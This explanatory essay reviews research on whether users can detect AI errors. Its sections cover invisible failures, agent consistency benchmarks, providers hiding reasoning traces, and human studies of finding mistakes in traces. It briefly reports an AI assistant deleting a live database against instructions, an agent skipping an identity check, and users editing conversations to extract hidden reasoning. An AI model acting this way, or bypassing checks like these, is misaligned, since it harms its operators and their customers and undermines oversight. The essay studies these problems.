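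The labels came from AI models, because checking a single chat by hand can take extensive research. Three models first tagged each turn with signals such as false confidence or user frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, without the chat itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and of what type. GPT-5.4 did the same for a sample of 10,000 chats and agreed with Opus on 94% about whether there was a failure and whether it was visible. But both models read the same reports, so their agreement can't show that the tags were right. When they worked from the chats alone, they agreed on 86%. A falsehood plausible enough to fool both the user and the labelling models would not be counted.

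The chats date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also gave four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, although Opus was judging some of its own answers. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which was almost inevitable because the original users never saw the new answers.

How many failures a user misses may depend on how they work with the model. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), by the same researchers, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate users' skill with AI in about 21,000 chats. The least skilled users met a failure in 24% of their chats, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. The most skilled met one in 64%, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but only 22.1% were invisible. If users counted only the failures they reacted to, the first group would record a failure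 in about 3% of chats and the second in about 50%. Part of the link between skill and visibility comes from the method, because the ratings gave credit for questioning the model's output. Even so, two people can count very different numbers of failures for reasons that have little to do with the model.

Even a correct calculation can mislead if the errors are miscounted. The office manager could treat 32 correct refunds in a row as strong evidence against the deep fault, because an assistant with that fault would rarely get so many right. But if the manager notices only one in five of the wrong refunds, such an assistant has a 52% chance of producing 32 refunds that all look correct.

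### Giving up too early and trusting too long

After people notice a mistake, they can trust a model too little. For *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake.

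This is compatible with the finding that users let many of a chatbot's failures pass, because the same customer can do both. They may accept a fluent, well-presented answer that puts their refund at $371, leave it unchecked for months, then abandon the assistant the day they catch an error. They keep losing money while the error goes unnoticed, and after abandoning the assistant they may turn to a clerk who makes more mistakes.

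Dietvorst and colleagues studied forecasting algorithms, not chatbots, and people may treat generative tools less harshly. In the diagram experiment, average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure in ten to 24 after three and 21 after five. A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. People bid low even for the best tool, and bids fell by much less than the extra failures justified. Some people may have bid low because they doubted their own ability to write the instructions. The experiment also had no group that saw no failures, so it can't show whether the first failure caused most of the drop in bids.

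Explaining why a system makes mistakes can keep users from losing trust in it, but it can also lead them to trust it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students given that explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

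The extra trust was deserved when the aid was reliable, because people had overreacted to its errors, but the explanation also raised trust in an unreliable aid, which didn't deserve it. Knowing why an aid might err doesn't tell people how often it errs or whether it has other faults, since the same reason can apply to good and bad aids. Similarly, if the airline told its customers that the assistant sometimes uses the wrong day's exchange rate, they would have good reason to check refunds involving two currencies, but no new reason to trust the rest. Many would probably trust the rest more anyway, because a named cause makes the failure look like an edge case.

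## How far can testing and checking replace a view of the reasoning?

A user may not need to see the refund assistant's reasoning or know why it failed if tests show that it nearly always pays the right amount, or if someone checks each refund before the money goes out. People already use many tools without knowing how they work, and some philosophers think they are right to do so.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

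*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this view for computer simulations, which involve far more steps than a person could check. It starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, gave the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, which wouldn't follow if a bad machine had made today's by luck.

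On Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps. They do need reasons to think the simulation reliable, and these can come from four sources:

- verification, which checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation, which compares its results with the real world
- robustness analysis, which looks at whether different models give the same result
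- a record of past successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which is weak evidence by itself

Durán has since extended the account to other kinds of algorithm. Some of it applies easily to the refund assistant. The airline could compare the assistant's refunds with refunds its clerks have calculated, and record the results. Verification is harder, because nobody designed the model's internal steps to carry out the refund rule. Agreement between several language models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independently built simulations. As Rabanser and colleagues note, language models often share training data and fail in similar ways.

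Medicine offers practical examples of this argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. By this reasoning, an airline that replaces an accurate assistant with a less accurate one it can understand is choosing to pay more wrong refunds. But it isn't always necessary to choose between accuracy and understanding. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even a rough explanation of a system's output can make the doctors who use it more accurate.

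The analogy with drug trials is weaker for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund. A trial tests one drug on a stated condition and measures an outcome chosen in advance. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents have no settled equivalents. It's unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. Users can ask it for almost anything, and the software and data around it keep changing. The airline could stay closer to the conditions of a trial by using the assistant only for the kinds of booking it has tested, but the airline would first have to know which kinds to tell apart.

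Humphreys has a different objection, that counting successes ignores how bad the failures are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with a face-recognition system that almost always identifies the right suspect but once picks out the wrong person. The mistake barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys would say it gives us grounds to stop calling the system reliable.

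Durán replies that this depends on whether the error was random or systematic, and suggests running the system again to find out. If the same serious error recurs in independent runs, it is very unlikely to be bad luck. If the error was random, the user can go on trusting the system. It would be risky to draw that conclusion about a language model from a good rerun, because a fault that affects only some runs will still be there.

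When errors are systematic, Durán would limit judgments of reliability to particular contexts. If a face-recognition system works on bare faces but not on masked ones, its users should suspend their trust where people wear masks and keep it elsewhere. A customer should treat an edge-case failure in the same way, but someone first has to identify the context in which the system fails. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, could not store the new rocket's higher velocity reading. The software's successful use on Ariane 4 had not revealed this problem, and investigators had to trace the failure to a particular step in the program.

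In another of Durán's cases, a system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had allowed for that possibility. Durán proposes that people scrutinise the outputs that matter most, but concedes that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

Reliabilism can help a customer decide whether to believe the next refund, but it helps much less in working out what went wrong with the last one. If the airline has shown that the assistant gets 99% of refunds right, a customer who knows only this has good reason to believe the next refund, whether explanation A or explanation B is true. But under A, a customer who paid in two currencies has only a 50% chance of getting the right amount, and the 99% figure doesn't show this. The airline has more responsibility than the customer. *Responsible Assessment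 of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the people responsible for a system can't assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

### Measuring reliability from outside

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability without looking at the reasoning. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests used 26 of the airline tasks from τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. They ran each task five times with the same instructions. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, simulated tool failures, and changed the format of the data, for example by writing dates differently. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

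From the five identical runs, they calculated outcome consistency, which measures how far an agent succeeds or fails on the same tasks each time. If p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task, that task scores

(2p − 1)²

and outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task it never solves. A task that it solves half the time scores 0. So an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks has an outcome consistency of 1, and one that solves every task half the time has an outcome consistency of 0, although both are 50% accurate.

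The formula can also be written as 1 − 4p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is the variance between runs, the score depends only on how much results vary from run to run. Five runs give a rough estimate of that variance. An agent that solved every task half the time would score about 0.2 on average rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all come out the same way.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, even though the researchers turned off random token sampling wherever they could. Newer models were not reliably more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their runs differ more. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

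Rewording the instructions also caused failures, even when the new wording kept the meaning and added the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users type. Most of the leading models handled these changes on the airline tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

Most models did nearly as well as usual when tools failed or data changed format, but the tool failures were a mild test. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but their published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times. Under that procedure, only about 2% of calls would still fail after the retries.

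Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but all the models were still overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, for most models, picking the answers the model was most confident about was no better than picking answers at random.

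The researchers combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence estimates into one reliability score. Across models released over 24 months, the score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. This may be partly because most models already handled tool failures and format changes well, which left the robustness part of the score little room to rise. A separate check for broken rules found fewer violations in the newest models. For every model, the most common violation was a financial error, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount.

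These results come from only two sets of tasks, each run with a single version of the software that connects models to their tools. GPT-4o, an older language model, judged the rule violations. Turning off randomness in the models' outputs may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. Models released since May 2026 may be more reliable.

### Consistent failures can still be scattered

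Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency still needs checking as models improve, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep setting harder ones. They accept that a model that is always right would also be perfectly consistent. They add that developers can debug a fixed, identifiable set of failures and users can avoid them, but neither can do this when failures occur on different tasks each time.

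The refund assistant shows what is right in both positions. Suppose it gets 1% of refunds wrong overall:

| What is wrong | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| The same half of two-currency bookings fail every time | 1 |
| Every two-currency booking has an even chance of failing on each run | 0.98 |
| The same 1% of bookings, scattered across all kinds, fail every time | 1 |
| Every booking has a 1% chance of failing on each run | 0.96 |

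At 99% accuracy, the score has to lie between 0.96 and 1, whatever the fault. The objection is therefore right that high accuracy guarantees a consistent-looking agent. But a user still needs to know what causes the remaining 1% of errors, and the score hardly helps in finding that out.

Like the split into bias and variance, a consistency score can't distinguish explanation A from explanation B, because both score 1 in their most repeatable form (the first and third rows). Even when the same cases fail every time, users may not be able to identify them. If the assistant estimates refunds from similar cases, the bookings it repeatedly gets wrong may have nothing in common that a customer could see. Consistency also isn't necessarily a good sign. Some agents were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they kept getting them wrong.

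To separate them, the airline has to go back to individual bookings, as the office manager did. It could take a booking that failed, change only the currency of the baggage fee, and run both versions several times in a test system. If the error goes away with the second currency, and the same happens with other bookings, A becomes much more likely. A customer can't run this experiment, because they can only cancel a real trip once.

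### Unclear requests and changing plans

Results can vary between runs for reasons other than chance in the model. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. One agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% every time, so its results varied on about 42% of the tasks.

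The researchers looked at three possible causes: chance during the run, unclear instructions, and differences in how the agent planned the task. To test for chance, they ran three smaller models without the random draw of tokens or the variation caused by busy servers. Two then solved more tasks in all three attempts, but the third solved fewer, falling from 22% to 17%. All three models still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another.

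The researchers tried other changes with three stronger models. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in all three of its runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the computer environment | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined over two rounds of earlier runs | 65% | 66% | 42% |
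| Original instructions, with specific feedback and up to five retries | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Clearer instructions helped every model, though only slightly in Kimi's case. The researchers based these instructions on the program that marked the tasks, so they stated what it would accept. The researchers tried not to make the tasks trivial, but some of the gain may come from the extra information. Telling the agent what specifically had gone wrong also worked better than telling it only that it had failed and letting it try again.

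An assistant may also be inconsistent because the request is unclear. A customer who asks it to "sort out" a cancelled trip might want cash or a voucher, and the assistant may guess differently on different days. The customer can test this without seeing the assistant's reasoning by asking again and spelling out what they want. If the answers stop varying, the original wording was probably the cause.

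Differences in planning are harder to investigate from outside. To write better plans, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues needed records of the agent's earlier runs and had to know which runs had really succeeded. The plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but at first made Claude less reliable, possibly because the records missed some of the changes Claude made through code. The researchers don't estimate each cause's share of the failures. The causes also overlap, since an unclear instruction can lead an agent to make a different plan each time.

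### When checking the output is enough

A user who can easily check every answer has less need to know what kind of fault a model has. This is possible when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, and computer-checked proofs are the clearest example. The model writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. A bad step will fail the check whether the model found the proof by insight or by guesswork. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended to prove.

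Code with good tests comes close to this. To test a program that sorts a list, a user can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. But tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so a booking program can pass hundreds of them and still fail on 29 February. Engineers can also read code. If the assistant wrote a refund program once, instead of working out each refund itself, the airline could inspect the program and trace any error to a particular line.

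A refund is much harder to check. To find out that the customer is owed $412 and not $371, someone has to look up the right exchange rate and apply the airline's rules to both payments, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. Easier checks exist, such as blocking any refund larger than the original payment, but they would let $371 through.

Customers may not expect to have to check what a chatbot tells them. Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. It told him that he could claim the discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that he should have checked the information elsewhere, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

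Checks also need correct answers to compare against, and even specialists struggle to produce them. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, including wrong answers in the answer key. The agents' measured accuracy rose significantly without the faulty tasks. Anyone relying on the original key would have blamed the agents for some of its errors.

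A correct result can hide a fault in how the agent reached it. τ-bench counts a task as solved if the database ends up in the right state. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent makes the booking change a caller asked for but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so the database is correct, but a thief who guessed a reference could change a booking the same way. To catch this, the airline would need a record of the agent's steps.

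A check is also most useful before the output takes effect. Programmers can review a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, and Rabanser and colleagues think this helped such tools spread despite their imperfect reliability. An agent that acts without review can do damage before anyone checks its work. For example, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

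If checking every refund costs too much, the airline has to choose which ones to check, and the best choice depends on the kind of fault. Of 10,000 bookings, 200 involve two currencies. Under explanation A, a clerk who checks those 200 will catch all 100 wrong refunds. Under explanation B, the clerk will catch only about two of them that way, and would have to check all 10,000 bookings to be sure of finding the rest.

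## How much of the reasoning do users see, and does it help them find errors?

Reading the assistant's reasoning for each refund might be quicker than recalculating it, and a mistake in the reasoning might also point to other bookings at risk. Whether this helps depends on how much of the reasoning the provider reveals and how well people spot mistakes in it.

### What the main products show

People use these models either through the provider's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or through another company's product, which sends requests to the model and receives its answers through the provider's programming interface (API). The refund assistant would be the second kind, so customers would see only what the provider sent to the airline and the airline passed on.

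According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, as it stood in late November 2026, no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 omit it unless the developer asks for it. Without that request, the airline's software would receive an empty field and an encrypted copy of the trace, which it sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. Telling the assistant to write out its reasoning in the answer may not work either, because several recent models may refuse.

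OpenAI and Google had similar rules in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes an interface that hides the raw trace and returns a summary only if the developer asks for one. Some developers must verify their organisation first. *Gemini thinking* covers a test version of Google's interface, which returns only the final answer unless the developer turns on summaries. Both companies have released newer models since, so the details may have changed. All three providers charge developers for the full trace, including the part they never see.

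Consumer apps show a little more of the reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compared the apps and programming interfaces of seven providers in March 2026. The table combines that survey with the three providers' own guides.

| Provider | Its own app | Its programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary | Summary on request (by default on some older models) |
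| OpenAI | Summary | Summary on request |
| Google | Summary | Summary on request |
| xAI | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral | Full trace | Full trace |

Chen and colleagues say Anthropic's interface returns the raw reasoning trace for an older model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's guide contradicts this, and the table follows the guide.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can also read the full trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises companies not to show the raw trace to their users. It recommends showing a summary written by another model, which also blocks harmful content, as in ChatGPT. If the airline ran its assistant on gpt-oss and followed this advice, its engineers could read every trace, but its customers would see only summaries.

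A summary may leave out the detail that matters. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the capital of France, and most of the summary is about keeping the answer brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. For the customer who got $371, a summary might read "converted the fare and applied the refund rule", which would be true whether the model used the exchange rate from the right day or the wrong one.

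### Why providers hold the trace back

Anthropic says it encrypts reasoning traces mainly to stop rivals from copying its models. A company can train its own model on the reasoning of a better one, a technique called distillation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this often happens on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. Encryption alone didn't prevent it, because users could edit earlier parts of a conversation to get Claude to print the hidden reasoning. On its newest models, Anthropic's interface now rejects conversations edited this way unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning from them. Anthropic also says that copied models can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and that traces can contain private information.

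Speed is another reason, since the answer starts to arrive sooner if the interface doesn't send a summary first. OpenAI also warns that a raw trace may contain harmful content or reveal the deployer's private instructions. For the airline, those might include the amount above which a refund goes to a human, which a dishonest customer could exploit.

These reasons have little to do with whether a trace would help the customer. A single refund trace would be of little use to a rival. But a provider that hides traces to prevent copying can't easily exempt honest customers, because it can't be sure which accounts are honest.

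### When developers lost the view

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro originally showed its raw reasoning, which developers used to work out why their products failed. When Google replaced it with a summary in 2025, VentureBeat reported that developers responded angrily on Google's developer forum. One wrote that they could no longer diagnose problems accurately. Another described having to guess why the model had failed, which led to frustrating, repetitive attempts at a fix.

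Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app. Kilpatrick accepted that developers had good uses for the raw trace and said Google could explore bringing it back in AI Studio, its tool for developers. In May 2026, Google still offered only summaries of the reasoning through its programming interface, and recommended reading them to understand failures.

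The complaints show that developers relied on the traces, but not that the traces led them to the right diagnosis. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces, and gave the example of DeepSeek R1 producing 30 pages of text to solve a simple planning problem. Kambhampati thought summaries would be easier for users to follow, but questioned how well they reflect what the model did.

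In July 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lost the summaries too. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that an empty placeholder had replaced them on 9 July. A fix soon removed the placeholders, but the user found that Codex now returned only headings. The user tested the same model through Codex and through OpenAI's paid programming interface, asking it each time how to find one counterfeit coin among twelve in three weighings. Codex returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the paid interface returned full paragraphs. The thread contains no explanation from OpenAI.

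This comparison is informal, with only one run of each, but it suggests that people using the same model may see different amounts of its reasoning depending on the product. Even the paragraph that the user quoted as "genuinely detailed" is mostly about wording, such as keeping the proof short and making clear which pan of the scale goes down. Someone looking for a mistake in the weighing strategy would have learned little from it.

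### Finding planted mistakes

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people find its mistakes. They recruited 50 people in classes at their university. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, presenting its reasoning in six formats. They kept 27 problems for which all six versions reached the right answer, then planted a single mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning traces for nine of those problems.

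Each participant saw one of these nine problems in all six formats, some with a planted mistake and some without, and had to say which step was wrong, if any. At the end, participants chose the format they liked best.

| Format | Liked it best | Located the planted mistake | Saw a mistake in a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
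| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

Plain reasoning gave the best results, although slightly more people preferred to see a plan first. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people like do not necessarily help them check an answer.

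Some of these differences are small. The plan-first format won the vote by 13 people to 11. The false-alarm rates also rest on few judgments, because each participant judged each format only once. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would match 2 and 5 false alarms out of 26. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is much harder to explain by chance.

The test was also easier than checking a real refund. The traces had fewer than four steps on average. Participants saw the same problem six times, so they could sometimes find a mistake by remembering a correct version, which a customer doesn't have. The mistakes were planted, and real ones may be harder to spot. The study also used only one model.

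Even so, suppose a clerk at the airline reads the traces of 10,000 refunds, 100 of which are wrong, and does as well as participants did with plain reasoning. The clerk would flag about 95 of the wrong refunds and about 760 correct ones, so only about one in nine flagged refunds would be wrong. Recalculating the flagged refunds would still be much less work than recalculating all 10,000. With the plan-first format, the clerk would flag 57 of the wrong refunds and about 1,900 correct ones. Both estimates assume that every wrong refund leaves a visible mistake in the trace, and that people do as well when mistakes are rare as when they are common.

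The way reasoning is presented can also help users find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people solutions to school mathematics problems, most with a planted error. Participants caught 73.5% of the errors when they read the solution as plain text and 85.6% when they saw it as an interactive diagram. They also took less time with the diagram, 58 seconds per problem instead of 65.

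This may not conflict with the results for the plan-first format. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it looked, whereas the other study's formats also changed what the model wrote. A plan gives the reader more text to check, and a sensible plan may make the steps after it look sounder than they are. Zhou and colleagues' collection also had nine faulty solutions for every correct one, which favoured people who were suspicious of everything.

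### Mistakes that readers miss

Some kinds of mistake are much easier to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation in which a model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had altered the others to leave out an important step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

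| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Step left out | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error in a sound explanation, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing too. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice a missing step, they have to know that it belongs there. Park and colleagues point out that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. They also examined unaltered explanations from six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw.

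The wrong refund could easily involve an omission. If the assistant treated the whole booking as paid in one currency, its trace might never mention the other. A customer who doesn't know the airline's rules could read every line without finding anything wrong. The error is even harder to find in a summary, which omits details by design. If the summary doesn't mention the exchange rate, the reader can't tell whether the assistant skipped that step or the model that wrote the summary left it out.

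Readers' trust correlated strongly with whether they agreed with the model's verdict (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Those who missed the error in a flawed explanation rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7 on average, almost as high as the 3.23 from those who had read a sound explanation. Those who reported an error gave an average rating of 1.99. Readers reported errors less often when the wording was confident (40.5%) than when it was cautious (50.4%).

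Finding an error could itself lower both agreement and trust, so the correlation doesn't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless. Moral questions also differ from refunds, which have a correct amount. Still, the result suggests that a trace will help most when the user already has a reason to doubt the answer. A customer who knows that the airline owes $412 will look for the step where $41 was lost, while one who hasn't worked out the refund will see a calculation and an amount that both look reasonable.

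Another AI model could check the trace, but it may miss the same kinds of errors. Park and colleagues gave the task to six models, which found 70 to 94% of the contradictions but only 30 to 68% of the omissions. When the researchers asked specifically about missing steps, detection rose to 90%, but the checker also found fault with half of the sound explanations.

### What happens with real mistakes

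Researchers know exactly where a planted mistake is, but a model's own mistakes may look different from planted ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used real answers from DeepSeek R1 to difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian university entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

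Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw something different: the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Separate models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
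| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. Their judgments were correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the answer-only group. Palod and colleagues describe traces as "persuasive but not informative" and write that they make people accept more answers whether or not these are right, which understates how much the full trace helped. But it didn't help people catch wrong answers, which is what the refund customer needs.

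People shown arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they still accepted nearly half. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The summary, which is closest to what most products show, made little clear difference either way.

The worry about persuasion predates reasoning models. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, which found that explanations from earlier kinds of AI made people more likely to agree with a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Those explanations were usually lists of the most important factors or something similar. A reasoning trace reads more like a person working through a problem, which may make it more convincing.

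Palod and colleagues also asked participants after each question whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When participants found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted only 36% but judged 67% correctly. The researchers explain that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a warning sign even if the reader can't find the mistake, although this is based on fewer than 100 judgments.

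Since right answers can also come with flawed working, a customer who finds a bad step still has to work out the refund.

### Reading a full-length trace

Real traces can be far longer than those in most of these experiments. According to OpenAI, a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and the longest traces would fill dozens of pages.

Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to look for errors in a sample trace. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. Others couldn't tell which earlier statements a conclusion depended on, particularly when the model had corrected itself. To check a step, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew. An airline customer would have the same trouble and wouldn't have these users' experience to draw on.

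The researchers then built a tool that marks doubtful steps for the reader to check. On 13 traces of 28 to 154 statements, it usually found more of the errors than a simpler method, but it also raised more false alarms. In one trace, it wrongly rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive numbers, then flagged 18 steps in a row because of that mistake. The tool shows how the flagged steps depend on one another, so a reader can trace such a run back to a single claim and check that claim.

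*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better layout makes full reasoning traces easier to understand. Its 18 participants read traces from DeepSeek R1 as plain text or in one of two interactive layouts, which grouped the steps into phases and summarised each phase. With the interactive layouts, participants described the model's strategy better, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for plain text, and found the task easier.

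This evidence is about understanding the reasoning rather than finding errors in it. The problems were easy, and 16 or 17 of the 18 participants judged the answer correctly whichever format they used. The traces also contained a lot of rechecking, which made up 88% of the steps for a simple question about dates. Some participants had more doubts after seeing repeated hesitation and checking in the traces. A customer could likewise mistake routine double-checking for a sign of trouble.

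People may also misjudge which parts of a trace matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from traces by two models and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted it as dependent on the removed one. They then showed 80 people a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

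In one question about a runner who does 60-metre sprints, the trace contains the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." When an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step was removed, the model went on to something else instead of writing that sentence. Most readers would probably connect the sentence to an earlier one that repeats the distance from the problem, but removing that one made no difference, presumably because the model still had access to the problem itself.

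The test is harsh because people naturally look for the sentence that supports a claim, not the one that prompted the model to make it. A user can check whether a refund is correct from the supporting sentence alone, but to work out why the assistant went wrong, they need to know what influenced it. Levy and colleagues found that people did little better than chance at identifying this influence.

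### From one mistake to the next case

All these studies asked people about the trace or answer in front of them, and none tested whether finding a mistake helped people predict how the model would do on another case. Park and colleagues came closest by asking whether people would trust the system to make similar judgments, but they didn't check whether that trust was justified.

Planted mistakes couldn't have answered the question, because the researchers put them there and they don't show where the model itself tends to fail. The answers from DeepSeek R1 contained real mistakes, but participants judged each answer separately and had no reason to look for a pattern.

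The refund customer can't tell from a single mistake which explanation is correct. A conversion at the wrong day's rate fits explanation A, but it could also be an isolated slip (explanation C), or the assistant may have estimated $371 and then written a calculation to match (explanation B).

The airline could learn more by comparing the traces of several wrong refunds. Suppose each trace has four steps, one of which converts the currency. If explanation A is right, the mistake will always be in the conversion. Assume that if explanation B is right, the mistake is equally likely to be in any of the four steps. If a clerk always identifies the faulty step correctly, each mistake found in the conversion favours A by 4 to 1, because the clerk would find it there every time under A and a quarter of the time under B.

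Real readers are less accurate. Suppose a clerk who misses the right step picks one of the other three at random. At the success rates from the six-format study, naming the conversion would favour A by 3.8 to 1 with plain reasoning and by 2.3 to 1 with the plan-first format. If the clerk named the conversion in three wrong refunds, the combined odds would be about 56 to 1 with plain reasoning and 12 to 1 with the plan-first format. These odds hold only if the mistake written in the trace is the one that produced the wrong amount.

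## Does the stated reasoning show what produced the answer?

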